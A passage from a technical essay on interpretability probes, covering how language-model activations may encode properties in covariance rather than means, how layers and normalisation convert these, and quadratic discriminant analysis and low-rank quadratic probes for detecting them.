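Probes can therefore generalise if networks represent exclusive-ors more weakly than the features they combine. In Marks's data, the presence of "not" lay along the first principal component and the name along the third, while their exclusive-or was visible only from about the sixth component onward. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" worked less well on statements with it.

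### Competing explanations

Exclusive-ors might be linearly readable by chance, because an activation passes through many nonlinear steps and has thousands of dimensions, so some direction may happen to fit. If so, a network that has learned nothing should show the effect too. Marks tested this by shuffling LLaMA's weights within each parameter matrix. The name and "not" were still linearly readable, but the probe for their exclusive-or reached at most 75% accuracy. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. However, a reader who passed random vectors through ten untrained layers found that the exclusive-or became readable if the input contained many copies of each feature. Trained transformers often store features redundantly, and shuffling may destroy that redundancy.

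Marks gave most weight to a second possibility, that exclusive-ors are a by-product of other features that the network has reason to compute. A network that stores "first name is Michael" and "last name is Jordan" would probably also store "is Michael Jordan". With features coded as 0 and 1,

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b)

so a linear probe that has access to the two features and their conjunction can compute the exclusive-or. For arbitrary pairs, the probe would have to combine many features that each correlate slightly with the conjunction. This account predicts a weak signal that disappears when the weights are shuffled, and Marks observed both. But near-perfect accuracy would require either a large number of such features or very little noise, and Marks was not satisfied with it.

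Interference is a simpler possible explanation. Networks compute many features with the same neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). If features a and b interfere in a shared head, the network will represent a slightly differently when b is present, which breaks the parallelogram even if the conjunction of a and b isn't useful. The reader who proposed this expected a small gap between the classes and some effect even in small models. Evidence from one small model is limited. In Pythia-70m, a probe exceeded 75% accuracy only at the last layer and at one reported point in training.

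Finally, exclusive-ors may be useful in themselves. This is plausible for negation. "Paris is not in Spain" is true because the statement without "not" is false, so the exclusive-or of truth and negation tells the network whether the underlying claim holds. *Truth is Universal* (2024) showed that true and false statements separate along one direction when they are affirmative and along a different one when they contain a negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses the same four groups and calls the difference between these two directions the polarity direction. It is

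(AT − AF) − (NT − NF) = (AT + NF) − (AF + NT)

where each pair of letters is the mean of a group: affirmative or negated, true or false. The right-hand side is twice the difference in means for the exclusive-or of truth and negation. So when the two truth directions differ, this exclusive-or is mean-coded. Comparisons such as "larger than" and "smaller than" are an informative exception. In *Truth is Universal*, they separate along the general truth direction but not along the polarity direction, as expected if the model treats neither phrase as a negation.

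It is hard to explain why a network would represent "true" XOR "banana" by saying that the feature is useful. One reply suggested that early layers compute many combinations before the network has enough information to determine which ones it will need. If so, exclusive-ors that serve no purpose should become weaker in networks that have been compressed or have reached very low loss. Nobody in the discussion tested this.

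### Later tests

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons followed by a linear readout. The network received 100 yes-or-no inputs, exactly three of which were on at a time, and had to output, for every pair of inputs, whether both were on. In the solution it learned, every neuron responds to every input with one of two weights, usually one positive and one negative.

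For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to their weights on those inputs. The groups respond differently to the four combinations of inputs, so a weighted sum of their responses can compute any function of the two inputs. Exclusive-ors can therefore also be read out linearly from a network trained only on conjunctions.

Newgas also explains why probes might still favour the original features. In an example with typical weights, the weight vector needed to read out the exclusive-or is about 2.4 times the length of the one needed to read out a single input. Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, so a probe that could use either will tend to use the input.

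This supports the by-product explanation, but it also makes a version of the chance explanation plausible again. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the pattern of readout weights was similar. Random mixing of sparse inputs can apparently be enough to produce this pattern, which fits poorly with the result from Marks's shuffled LLaMA. The toy network may be an easier case because its inputs are clean and independent, and its frozen version has thousands of neurons.

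*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on Rule 150, in which a cell's next value is the exclusive-or of its current value and its two neighbours' values. After the first layer, linear probes could partly read the neighbours' values but were at chance on the exclusive-or. After the second, they read the exclusive-or with 98.4% accuracy, so the second layer made it linearly readable. This is a weak test of whether exclusive-ors become linearly readable without the network specifically computing them, because the neighbours' values were only partly readable after the first layer.

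## How network layers turn covariance differences into mean differences

In the BlueDot network, a linear probe fails to find country at one layer but can find it at the next. A similar change has to happen in any network that learns to output a covariance-coded property. In most networks, each output is a weighted sum of the final hidden layer's activations plus a constant. This readout is linear, so the equal-means theorem limits it in the same way as a linear probe.

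The classes must therefore have different means by the final hidden layer. If an earlier layer encodes the property only as spread or correlation, a nonlinear step between the two has to convert it into a difference in means. Covariance coding can then be limited to the earlier layers, which is one reason for an auditor to check later ones.

### Spread into mean

A typical layer applies a linear map, adds a constant, and then applies a nonlinear activation function to each coordinate. If two classes have equal means, they still have equal means after the first two steps, so only the activation function can turn a covariance difference into a mean difference.

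If the input to a ReLU unit is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the unit's mean output is

s/√(2π) ≈ 0.40s

Two classes with standard deviations of 1 and 3 therefore have mean outputs of 0.40 and 1.20. GELU, a smoothed ReLU common in language models, gives 0.28 and 1.14.

The gap is largest when the inputs are centred on zero. If the layer's constant shifts both classes up or down by 3, the gap shrinks from 0.80 to 0.25, and a shift of 6 reduces it to 0.03. The unit acts like a linear one when the inputs are far above zero, because it passes on nearly all of them unchanged, and it outputs almost nothing for either class when they are far below zero.

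One ReLU unit discards the negative half of the inputs, so its output has an AUROC of only 0.57. A second unit with the opposite weights recovers the other half, because ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|. The sum has an AUROC of 0.80, the same as the squared coordinate, and a linear probe on the two units can apply the best distance rule.

Activation functions also create covariance differences from mean differences. If a coordinate has means of −1 and +1 in the two classes and a standard deviation of 1 in both, its variances after a ReLU are about 0.07 and 0.75. A covariance difference alone therefore does not show that a property is covariance-coded, since the means may differ as well.

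### Correlation into mean

Suppose two inputs each have variance 0.3 in both classes, but their covariance is +0.25 in the first class and −0.25 in the second. A ReLU unit that receives only one of the inputs has a mean output of 0.22 for both classes. If the linear step adds the inputs first, the difference in covariance becomes a difference in variance. The sum has variance 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1 in the first class and 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1 in the second. The ReLU's mean output increases with the variance of the sum, so it is about 0.42 for the first class and 0.13 for the second.

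These variances and covariances come from a version of the exclusive-or task that *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) uses to study how networks process such differences. The paper's method calculates each class's mean and covariance matrix layer by layer instead of following individual inputs. It treats the input to each activation function as normally distributed, which is reasonable in wide layers because that input is a sum of many small contributions.

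With squared error, the expected loss for a class equals the total variance of the network's outputs for that class plus the squared distance between their mean and the label. Training therefore moves each class's mean output towards its label and reduces the variation around that mean, so a difference between classes in input covariance has to become a difference in mean output.

The data in the exclusive-or task form four round clumps at (±0.5, ±0.5), and each class consists of two diagonally opposite clumps. The clumps overlap slightly, so the best possible accuracy is 97.5%. Fischer and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of ten units and the activation function z + z²/2. An input with mean μ and variance σ² then has a mean output of μ + μ²/2 + σ²/2, which includes half the input variance.

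Fischer and colleagues trained the network on three descriptions of the same data: the mean and covariance matrix of each class, the mean and covariance matrix of each of the four clumps, and ordinary samples. All three gave at least 91% accuracy, so the class covariances are enough to learn the task. The researchers call the four-clump description "mean coding", but the property is still covariance-coded, because the two classes have the same overall mean.

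After 2,000 training steps, the researchers switched descriptions and kept training. Switching from class covariances to clumps made the weights change about as fast as at the start of training, which suggests that the two descriptions lead to very different solutions. Switching from class covariances to samples caused a modest jump, and switching from clumps to samples caused none. Ordinary training therefore seems to favour the solution based on clumps. A network can solve a covariance-coded task by using finer structure than the covariance matrices describe, such as the four clusters on BlueDot's food axis.

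Fischer and colleagues also tested the approach on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Networks trained on the real images were about 94% accurate. Replacing each class with a Gaussian that had the same mean and covariance lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and tracking only means and covariances through the layers lowered it by 3.3 points in total. These results support the approximation, but they don't show how much the covariances contribute, because the digit classes also differ in their means.

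The approximation is weakest in the first layer, which can also convert higher-order differences. In another task, the classes had the same mean and covariance but different third-order statistics, which involve products of three coordinates. Ordinary networks were about 96% accurate, while a model that tracked only means and covariances performed at chance. Adding third-order statistics to the model in the first layer alone made it nearly as accurate as the networks.

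### The choice of activation function

A ReLU can be written as z/2 + |z|/2. The first part preserves a difference in means, and the second converts a difference in spread into a difference in means. Other activation functions may have only an odd part, like z/2, or only an even part, like |z|/2. If a function is odd, meaning that f(−z) = −f(z), its average output for a centred normal input is zero whatever the spread. If it is even, its output depends only on the input's size.

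Liao and Couillet (2018), in *On the Spectrum of Random Features Maps of High Dimensional Data*, derived a similar division for layers with random weights and many Gaussian inputs. They found that some functions preserve only differences in means, some only differences in covariance, and some both. They then tried to separate two classes without labels, by clustering the outputs of 32 random units. One task was to separate images of the digits 6 and 8, which differ mostly in their means. The other was to separate electrical brain recordings (EEG) of healthy volunteers from those of epileptic patients, which differ almost entirely in covariance. With 128 examples, the accuracies were as follows:

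| Activation function | What it preserves | Digits | EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Means | 87.3% | 69.6% |
| Error function (S-shaped) | Means | 86.6% | 67.7% |
| Absolute value | Covariances | 57.8% | 99.5% |
| Bell curve, exp(−z²/2) | Covariances | 58.7% | 99.8% |
| ReLU | Both | 82.3% | 91.0% |

The EEG data show that covariance differences occur in natural data, but these differences are in a network's inputs, not its learned activations.

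The division is less strict for trained networks, which can learn added constants that the random layers lacked. Liao and Couillet place the step function, which outputs 1 for positive inputs and 0 for the rest, among those that preserve only means. If two classes of inputs have mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 3, its average output is 0.5 for both. But if training adds a constant that moves the threshold to 1.57, the averages become 0.06 and 0.30. A trained network can therefore turn a difference in spread into a difference in means even with a function from the means-only group.

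### What normalisation removes

Large language models are usually transformers, in which each block adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. A block can add a mean difference without erasing the difference in spread it came from, so both may be present in later layers. Most current designs also normalise the vector before each block uses it, and this normalisation determines which differences in spread the block can convert into mean differences.

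RMSNorm is the most common normalization method, according to *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026). It divides an activation by the root mean square of its coordinates. The older LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the average of the coordinates. The division moves every activation onto a sphere, which keeps its direction but discards its length (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*).

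If class B's activations are distributed like class A's multiplied by 3, the two classes are identical after normalisation. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows that the information LayerNorm removes cannot be recovered from its output. The residual stream keeps the original length, so a quadratic probe on the residual stream may detect a difference that the next block cannot use directly.

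A difference in variance along a single direction survives normalisation. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that one coordinate has a standard deviation of 3 in class B. The mean square of the coordinates is about 1 for class A and 1.002 for class B. Normalisation therefore divides both classes by almost the same number, and the standard deviations in that coordinate remain close to 1 and 3.

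Normalisation can also convert a difference in spread into a difference in mean if the activations have a constant component. Ni and colleagues use this to solve the exclusive-or problem with only linear maps and normalisation. They put the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) in one class and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the other, rotate all four by 45 degrees, and replace the vertical coordinate with a constant 0.5. This places the first class at (0, 0.5) and the second at (0.71, 0.5) and (−0.71, 0.5). Scaling every point to length 1 raises the vertical coordinate to 1 for the first class but only to 0.58 for the second, so a linear readout can separate them.

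The same effect can occur in thousands of dimensions. Suppose both classes have the same mean vector m, whose coordinates have a root mean square of 1, and every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 3 in class B. The root mean square of an activation is then typically about √2 in class A and √10 in class B. RMSNorm divides each activation by its root mean square, so the class means become about 0.71m and 0.32m. A linear probe would miss the property in the residual stream but could find it just after normalisation.

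Some newer designs treat length differently. Dynamic Tanh replaces normalisation with an S-shaped function of each coordinate, so it does not completely remove overall length. Geodesic Normalization and the variants that Zhang and colleagues propose prevent blocks from changing the length of the residual stream, so a block cannot store a property in that length.

### Means are learned first

The order in which networks learn also favours means. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that classifiers first use simple statistics of their inputs, such as means and covariances, and later higher-order ones. They called this the distributional simplicity bias.

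Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one copy of an image network on the photographs and another on synthetic images drawn from Gaussians with the same class means and covariances. The two copies were equally accurate on real photographs for about the first 50 training steps. A network pretrained on a larger image collection also learned simple statistics first.

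Refinetti and colleagues tracked the order of learning more closely in a single artificial neuron. Its weights first lined up with the difference between the class means, δ, then turned towards Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the classes' average covariance matrix. Taking Σ into account gives the neuron a better direction, but if δ is zero, so is Σ⁻¹δ. A network can therefore use covariances in this sense without being able to detect a covariance-coded property.

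Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. They edited images of one class to match the mean and covariance of another. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of these images to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers also generated images that matched each class only in the statistics of individual pixel values. Accuracy on these images peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on images matched for means and covariances. On complex datasets, both accuracies later fell, often below chance, as the networks came to depend on higher-order statistics.

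Belrose and colleagues found a similar learning order in the Pythia language models, where the frequencies of single tokens and of token pairs correspond to first and second moments. The models' loss on text generated from single-token frequencies reached its first low point before their loss on text generated from pair frequencies did. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) also found, in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, that transformers learn interactions among a few tokens before those among many.

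*Sliding down the stairs* (2024) has the clearest later test of whether networks learn differences in mean before differences in covariance. Its two classes differ in mean, covariance and higher-order statistics, and the networks learned the differences in that order. Other studies mostly test whether networks learn covariances before higher-order statistics. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026), Ricci, Merger and Goldt trained a network to tell images of cotton from images of lace. They then swapped the higher-order structure between the classes but kept the pairwise correlations between pixels. Early in training the swap hardly changed the network's performance, but later it hurt it. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that networks trained to remove noise from images also learn lower-order statistics first.

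These experiments, like those in which Quirke and Belrose erased simple statistics from training data, are about a network's inputs. They suggest that a network will use a mean difference first if one is available. They don't show how its hidden layers store what it has learned, so they are only indirect evidence that covariance coding is rare in those layers.

### When no conversion is needed

The argument for a passing stage assumes that the property changes the network's average output, but some properties may change only how variable the outputs are. Suppose a network's food score is a text's position along an axis like BlueDot's, with country texts at −1 and 1 and the others at −3 and 3. The average food score is 0 for both groups. But when the scores are converted to probabilities, the more likely answer gets a probability of 73% for country texts and 95% for the others. Country therefore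 affects the network's confidence about food even though no hidden layer has turned the variance difference into a mean difference.

Vector length can affect confidence in a similar way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that change how evenly a model spreads probability over next tokens, with little effect on their ranking. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) explains that these neurons add large vectors in directions that the final readout almost ignores. The added vectors make the residual stream longer, so the final LayerNorm shrinks everything else. If the length doubles, scores of 2 and 0 for two tokens become 1 and 0, and the preferred token's probability falls from 88% to 73%. The effect depends only on the added vector's size, so its sign could vary in a way that leaves the class means equal. The effect disappears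 in models without LayerNorm.

A network also need not convert a property it doesn't use. A covariance difference that is a by-product of some other computation can remain in the final hidden layer without becoming a difference in means.

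## Quadratic discriminant analysis and quadratic probes

A network that uses a covariance-coded property usually has to turn it into a difference in means before the final readout. An auditor who examines an earlier layer needs a detector that performs this conversion, such as a quadratic probe. For Gaussian classes, quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) gives the best possible detector in closed form. The main difficulty is estimating the covariance matrices, which contain millions of numbers for a language model's activations.

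### From two Gaussians to a quadratic score

Suppose class A is Gaussian with mean μ_A and covariance matrix Σ_A, and class B is Gaussian with mean μ_B and covariance matrix Σ_B. In D dimensions, the log density of class A at a point x is

−½(x − μ_A)ᵀΣ_A⁻¹(x − μ_A) − ½ ln|Σ_A| − ½D ln 2π

where |Σ_A| is the determinant, the product of the variances along the eigenvectors of Σ_A. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds that x belongs to class B are the log density of B minus that of A, plus ln(π_B/π_A), where π_A and π_B are the class frequencies. The terms in 2π cancel, and multiplying out the brackets leaves

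s(x) = xᵀWx + w·x + b

W = ½(Σ_A⁻¹ − Σ_B⁻¹)

w = Σ_B⁻¹μ_B − Σ_A⁻¹μ_A

b = ½(μ_AᵀΣ_A⁻¹μ_A − μ_BᵀΣ_B⁻¹μ_B) + ½ ln(|Σ_A|/|Σ_B|) + ln(π_B/π_A)

In *WAQS*, Zhu and Khalili (2026) derive this formula for language model activations. QDA assigns x to class B when the score is positive. If the Gaussians are known exactly, no other rule makes fewer errors.

If the two covariance matrices are equal, W is zero and w becomes Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference in means. The score is then linear, and the method is called linear discriminant analysis (LDA). If the shared covariance matrix is also the identity, w is δ. The difference-in-means method is therefore QDA with these two extra assumptions. When δ is zero, w is zero in both LDA and the difference-in-means method, so neither can separate the classes.

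### Equal means in two dimensions

The earlier example with two correlated coordinates, p and q, shows the formula at work. Both classes have mean zero. With rows separated by semicolons, their covariance matrices and the inverses are

Σ_A = (5, −4; −4, 5), Σ_A⁻¹ = (1/9)(5, 4; 4, 5)

Σ_B = (5, 4; 4, 5), Σ_B⁻¹ = (1/9)(5, −4; −4, 5)

Both determinants are 9, so the log-determinants cancel. In W the diagonal entries cancel too, and the off-diagonal ones are 4/9. With equally common classes, the score is

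s = (8/9)pq

The best rule is therefore to check only whether p and q have the same sign. The score also indicates confidence. At p = 2 and q = 1, it is 1.78, which corresponds to an 86% probability of class B. LDA averages the two covariance matrices into 5 times the identity and gives every point the same score.

The log-determinants matter when one class is wider overall. Suppose the standard deviation in every direction is 1 for class A and 3 for class B. In two dimensions the score is (4/9)r² − 2 ln 3, where r is the distance from the centre. Without the log-determinant term, 2 ln 3, the score would never be negative and every point would be assigned to class B. With it, the boundary is a circle of radius 2.22. The accuracy is 84%, compared with 74% in one dimension, because each further direction adds evidence.

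### Too many numbers and too few examples

A symmetric D × D matrix has D(D + 1)/2 free entries. At a width of 4,096, W therefore has 8,390,656 free weights. Zhu and Khalili's figure of about 16.7 million counts every off-diagonal entry twice. QDA has to estimate two covariance matrices of this size.

Quadratic discriminant analysis cannot invert a class's covariance matrix when the class has fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. Once the mean is subtracted, n examples vary in at most n − 1 directions. With 1,000 examples per class at width 4,096, at least 3,097 directions have a sample variance of exactly zero, so inverting the matrix would require dividing by zero. Ramey, Stein and colleagues (2016), in *High-Dimensional Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, add that the sample estimates of the smallest remaining variances are too low. These errors matter a lot because inversion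 gives the directions with the smallest variances the largest weights.

The sample covariance matrix can be inverted when there are more examples than dimensions, but the inverse can still be inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. With twice as many examples as dimensions, the sample variances along the eigenvectors range from about 0.09 to 2.9, so the inverse overweights some directions almost twelvefold. With ten times as many examples as dimensions, or about 41,000 per class at width 4,096, they still range from 0.47 to 1.73. Two classes with identical true covariance matrices would therefore appear to differ, in directions determined by chance.

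### Shrinkage

The simplest repair is to add a constant γ to the sample variance in every direction, which replaces the sample covariance matrix Σ̂ with Σ̂ + γI. A more flexible method, which Friedman proposed in 1989 and Ramey and colleagues adapted, has two steps. The first mixes each class's covariance matrix with the pooled one, the average over the classes weighted by their sizes:

Σ̂_k(λ) = (1 − λ)Σ̂_k + λΣ̂_pool

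The second mixes the result with a multiple of the identity that has the same total variance:

(1 − γ)Σ̂_k(λ) + γ(tr Σ̂_k(λ)/D)I

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Both λ and γ lie between 0 and 1, and they are usually chosen by trying a grid of values and keeping the pair that best classifies held-out parts of the training data.

Pooling adds the other class's examples to each covariance estimate, but it also weakens the signal. At λ = 1, QDA becomes LDA and cannot detect a covariance-coded property. At λ = ½, the variances of 1 and 9 in the one-dimensional example become 3 and 7. The score still ranks points by their squared coordinate, so the AUROC stays at 0.80, but the boundary moves from 1.57 to 2.11 and accuracy falls from 74% to 72%.

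Shrinking a class's covariance matrix towards the identity reduces the differences in variance between directions. At γ = 1 without pooling, the matrix retains only the class's total variance, so a probe can distinguish classes with different total variances but not classes that differ only in how their variance is distributed across directions.

Zhu and Khalili use a one-parameter version, in which ± stands for either class:

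(1 − λ)[Σ̂_± + Σ̂_pool] + λ(tr Σ̂_±/D)I

The paper's formula adds the class and pooled covariance matrices instead of averaging them, so λ = 0 does not give ordinary QDA. In the one-dimensional example, the variances become 6 and 14, the boundary moves out to 2.98, and accuracy drops to 66% unless the user resets the cut-off. According to the paper, λ = 1 recovers the difference in means, but this is exact only if the classes have the same total variance. Otherwise, a term that depends on the squared length of x remains, and it may be the only useful part when the property is encoded in the covariance.

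*Stable Estimation of a Covariance Matrix Guided by Nuclear Norm Penalties* suggests that shrinkage probably helps QDA even more than LDA, but shrinkage cannot supply missing information. Ramey and colleagues show that in their version of QDA with shrinkage, directions in which no training example varies add the same amount to every class's score. Dropping those directions leaves about as many dimensions as training examples. With 5,000 dimensions, this cut the time needed to choose λ and γ from 25 minutes to 3 seconds. However, the classifier then ignores any property stored in the dropped directions.

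A classifier can do better by making a stronger assumption about the covariance, if that assumption holds. Sifaou, Kammoun and Alouini (2020), in *High-Dimensional Quadratic Discriminant Analysis under Spiked Covariance Model*, assume that the variance is the same in all but a few directions. Their classifier beat regularised QDA on synthetic and real data and needed less computation.

Even well-regularised QDA can miss a mean-coded property that LDA would find, which is a reason to run both. *A Large Dimensional Study of Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (Elkhalil, Kammoun and colleagues, 2017) analyses both methods as the number of dimensions and the number of examples grow together. In that setting, regularised QDA needs a distance between the class means that grows with the number of dimensions. Regularised LDA needs only a fixed distance, but does not seem to use differences in covariance.

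### Fewer directions

Another remedy is to fit the quadratic probe on the first k principal components of the activations. With 64 components, the quadratic part has only 2,080 weights. One of the BlueDot solutions reduced 64 dimensions to eight components this way, with little loss in performance.

Projecting activations onto their top principal components before fitting QDA can discard useful directions, because the components are ranked by total variance, while QDA depends on the ratio of the two classes' variances. A direction with class standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 is as informative as one with 1 and 3, but if thousands of other directions have a standard deviation of 1, the projection will discard the 0.1 and 0.3 direction.

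Lee and Kondor observed this loss even with a property that a linear probe can detect. They trained probes to tell singular from plural words in three Pythia models, with widths of 512, 768 and 1,024. A quadratic probe on 64 principal components had balanced accuracies of 0.900, 0.912 and 0.855, compared with 0.919, 0.926 and 0.929 for a linear probe on all the coordinates. In a simulation, they transferred probes between two artificial models through eight principal components. Accuracy fell from 0.996 to 0.573 when they added 56 dimensions of irrelevant variation, which displaced the signal from those components.

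Elkhalil and colleagues say it is an open question which directions to keep and how many. One alternative is to keep the directions that linear probes for other features use. Lee and Kondor built a 29-dimensional space from 30 grammatical probes. In the largest Pythia model, a quadratic probe on this space detected subject-verb disagreement with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.786 for a probe that used the raw activations and their coordinate-by-coordinate products. This approach would also have worked on the BlueDot network, where country shares an axis with food. It would miss a property encoded in the covariance if no mean-coded feature shared its direction.

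### Fewer products

A diagonal probe keeps the squares and drops all products of different coordinates, which leaves 4,096 quadratic weights at width 4,096. Its performance depends on the choice of axes. In the example above, it detects no difference between the classes along p and q, where their variances are equal. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the score into (4/9)(u² − v²), which a diagonal probe fits perfectly.

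Low-rank probes choose their own directions. Zhu and Khalili replace W with ½(UVᵀ + VUᵀ), where U and V are D × R matrices and R is small. The score becomes

s(x) = (Uᵀx)·(Vᵀx) + w·x + b

which is a sum of R products, each of two projections, plus a linear probe. At width 4,096, the whole probe has 12,289 weights for R = 1 and 135,169 for R = 16. Training on 256 examples took about 1.5 seconds at R = 1, twice as long as a linear probe.

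Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use weighted squares instead of products, and extend the score to higher powers:

s(x) = w·x + b + Σ_k Σ_r λ_r^[k] (u_r^[k]·x)^k

where k runs from 2 to the chosen degree, r runs from 1 to R, and each power has its own weights and directions. They call this a truncated polynomial classifier, because a user can stop after any power. They first fit an ordinary linear probe and freeze it, then train the squares by cross-entropy, freeze those, and go on to the cubes. If the activations are centred, the improvement from the second step measures what squares and products add to a linear probe. For a covariance-coded property, that step has to do all the work.

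The rank R counts squares in Oldfield and colleagues' paper and products of the form (u·x)(v·x) in the other. A single product has at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. It can represent an exclusive-or, which takes two squares with opposite signs. It cannot represent distance from the centre of a plane, as in the BlueDot network, because that needs two eigenvalues of the same sign and therefore two products. The papers' baselines also differ in the eigenvalue signs they allow. Oldfield and colleagues compare their method with a bilinear probe, xᵀAᵀAx, which has no negative eigenvalues. Its score can only rise with distance, so it can mark a class as more spread out than the other but not as less spread out.

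Low-rank quadratic probes also fail when the difference between classes is spread over many directions, each of which separates them only weakly. If class B has three times the standard deviation of class A in all 4,096 directions, the full QDA score is almost never wrong, but a rank-one probe, which squares the projection onto a single direction, is right only 74% of the time.

| Quadratic part | Free weights at width 4,096 | What it can miss |
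|---|---|---|
| Full symmetric matrix | 8,390,656 | Nothing, given enough data |
| Squares of coordinates | 4,096 | Correlations between coordinates |
| 64 principal components | 2,080 | Directions with low variance |
| One product of projections | 8,192 | Extra spread along several directions |
| 64 weighted squares | 262,208 | Differences spread over very many directions |

Low-rank probes are harder to train than their size suggests, because the loss is no longer convex in the weights. Lee and Kondor restarted most of their fits 30 to 50 times from random values and kept the best run. In a simpler test, the target was the product of two hidden numbers, which one product of projections can match exactly. The fitted low-rank probe explained 98.4% of the variance, while the full quadratic, with 11 times as many weights, explained all of it.

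### Why polynomials

Many functions other than squares and products could make a probe nonlinear. Lee and Kondor argue for polynomials because they think a probe's success should not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. They prove that if two networks always produce the same output scores, under standard conditions their final hidden layers differ only by an affine change of coordinates, x → Px + t with P invertible. A family of probes that depends on the choice of axes could therefore detect a property in one network and miss it in the other.

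Their theorem concerns families that consist of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of continuous functions. If every affine change of coordinates turns each member of such a family into a member of the same family, the family consists of all polynomials up to some degree, or of the zero function alone. Linear probes are the degree 1 case and quadratic probes are the degree 2 case.

The proof uses shifts, rescalings and general linear maps in turn. A finite-dimensional family that is closed under shifts also contains the derivatives of its members, which limits it to polynomials, exponentials, sine waves and products of these. Rescaling then rules out everything except polynomials. For example, a family that contains sin x must also contain sin 2x, sin 3x and so on, which no finite set of functions spans. Finally, invertible linear maps turn any one polynomial of the highest degree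 into all the others of that degree, and differentiation gives the lower degrees.

The word "only" in this result depends on requiring the class of probes to be closed under addition. Small neural networks with a trainable first layer can also absorb any affine change into their weights, but the theorem excludes them because the sum of two such networks needs twice as many units. Low-rank probes are not closed under addition either, but Lee and Kondor show separately that a linear change of coordinates preserves their rank. It does not preserve sparsity. For example, replacing x₁ with x₁ + x₂ turns the single term x₁² into x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂².

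The motivating symmetry is exact only at the final hidden layer, as Lee and Kondor acknowledge, and an auditor needs a quadratic probe least at that layer.

The theorem also concerns what a family can represent, not what training finds. Plain QDA meets the stricter requirement that refitting after a change of coordinates leaves every point's score the same. If the coordinates change by P, each covariance matrix becomes PΣPᵀ, and its inverse changes to compensate. Pooling preserves this property, but shrinking towards the identity does not, because PIPᵀ is generally not the identity. When Lee and Kondor retrained probes on Pythia-70m after 20 random changes of coordinates, the full quadratic and the rank-1 product probe both averaged an AUROC of 0.985, with standard deviations of 0.0040 and 0.0011 respectively.

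### Training time and overfitting

A full quadratic probe is slow to train by general-purpose methods, partly because they treat every product of two activations as a separate input. On the singular-plural task at width 512, Lee and Kondor's probe had 131,841 weights and took 44 minutes to train, compared with 38 seconds for a linear probe, and was no more accurate. At width 768 it had 296,065 weights, and training did not converge within their compute limit. QDA needs only averages and two matrix inversions.

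Overfitting is harder to avoid. In the subject-verb agreement experiment, Lee and Kondor trained a probe on the 1,830 squares and products of 60 probe scores, using 4,000 training pairs. A linear rule on N inputs can usually fit up to about 2N examples perfectly, even with random labels, so this probe was close to able to memorise its training set. Its training AUROC was at least 0.995 on all three Pythia models, but its test AUROC was 0.13 to 0.18 lower. The gap for the rank-1 product probe was 0.01 to 0.03, or 5 to 11 times smaller.

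By the same rule, a full quadratic probe at width 4,096 could memorise random labels for more than 16 million examples, so near-perfect training performance is not evidence that a property is encoded in the covariance. Restricting the probe to low rank reduces this capacity, but even a linear probe at this width can memorise several thousand examples. Oldfield and colleagues trained on roughly 69,000 prompts. They expect smaller datasets to need stronger regularisation, but did not test this.

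### Gaussian fit or logistic loss

QDA and a full quadratic probe trained with logistic loss both score activations with a quadratic function. If the classes are Gaussian, both approach the same rule as the amount of data grows. If not, they can differ considerably, because QDA uses only each class's mean and covariance matrix, while logistic loss depends on where the individual points fall.

Suppose class A is always at −1 or +1, while class B is at ±1.5 half the time and at ±6 the other half. Every point of class B is farther from the centre than any point of class A, so a quadratic rule can separate them perfectly, and logistic training finds one. QDA reaches only 75% accuracy, because the points at ±6 raise the variance of class B to 19.1. This puts the boundary 1.76 from the centre, so the points at ±1.5 are misclassified.

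QDA can also give poor probabilities even when it places the boundary correctly. In the simplified version of BlueDot's food axis, with class A at ±1 and class B at ±3, it gives class A points a 34% chance of belonging to class B. An auditor who uses QDA on activations that form clusters should choose the cut-off using held-out data and not read the scores as log-odds.

When examples are scarce, the training points can nearly always be separated perfectly at full width. Logistic loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, so the penalty on large weights determines which probe is learned. QDA with shrinkage also depends on a tuning parameter, but it makes better use of a small sample when its Gaussian assumption is roughly right. Zhu and Khalili compare the two fitting methods only as ways of steering a model, where neither is better on every measure.

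## Mahalanobis distance from a reference set

Quadratic probes need labelled examples of both classes, but an auditor often has examples of only one, such as inputs on which a model has behaved well. With those examples as a reference set, the Mahalanobis distance can serve as a detector. It measures how far an activation lies from the set's mean, in units of the set's spread in each direction.

If the reference activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance of an activation x is

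d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

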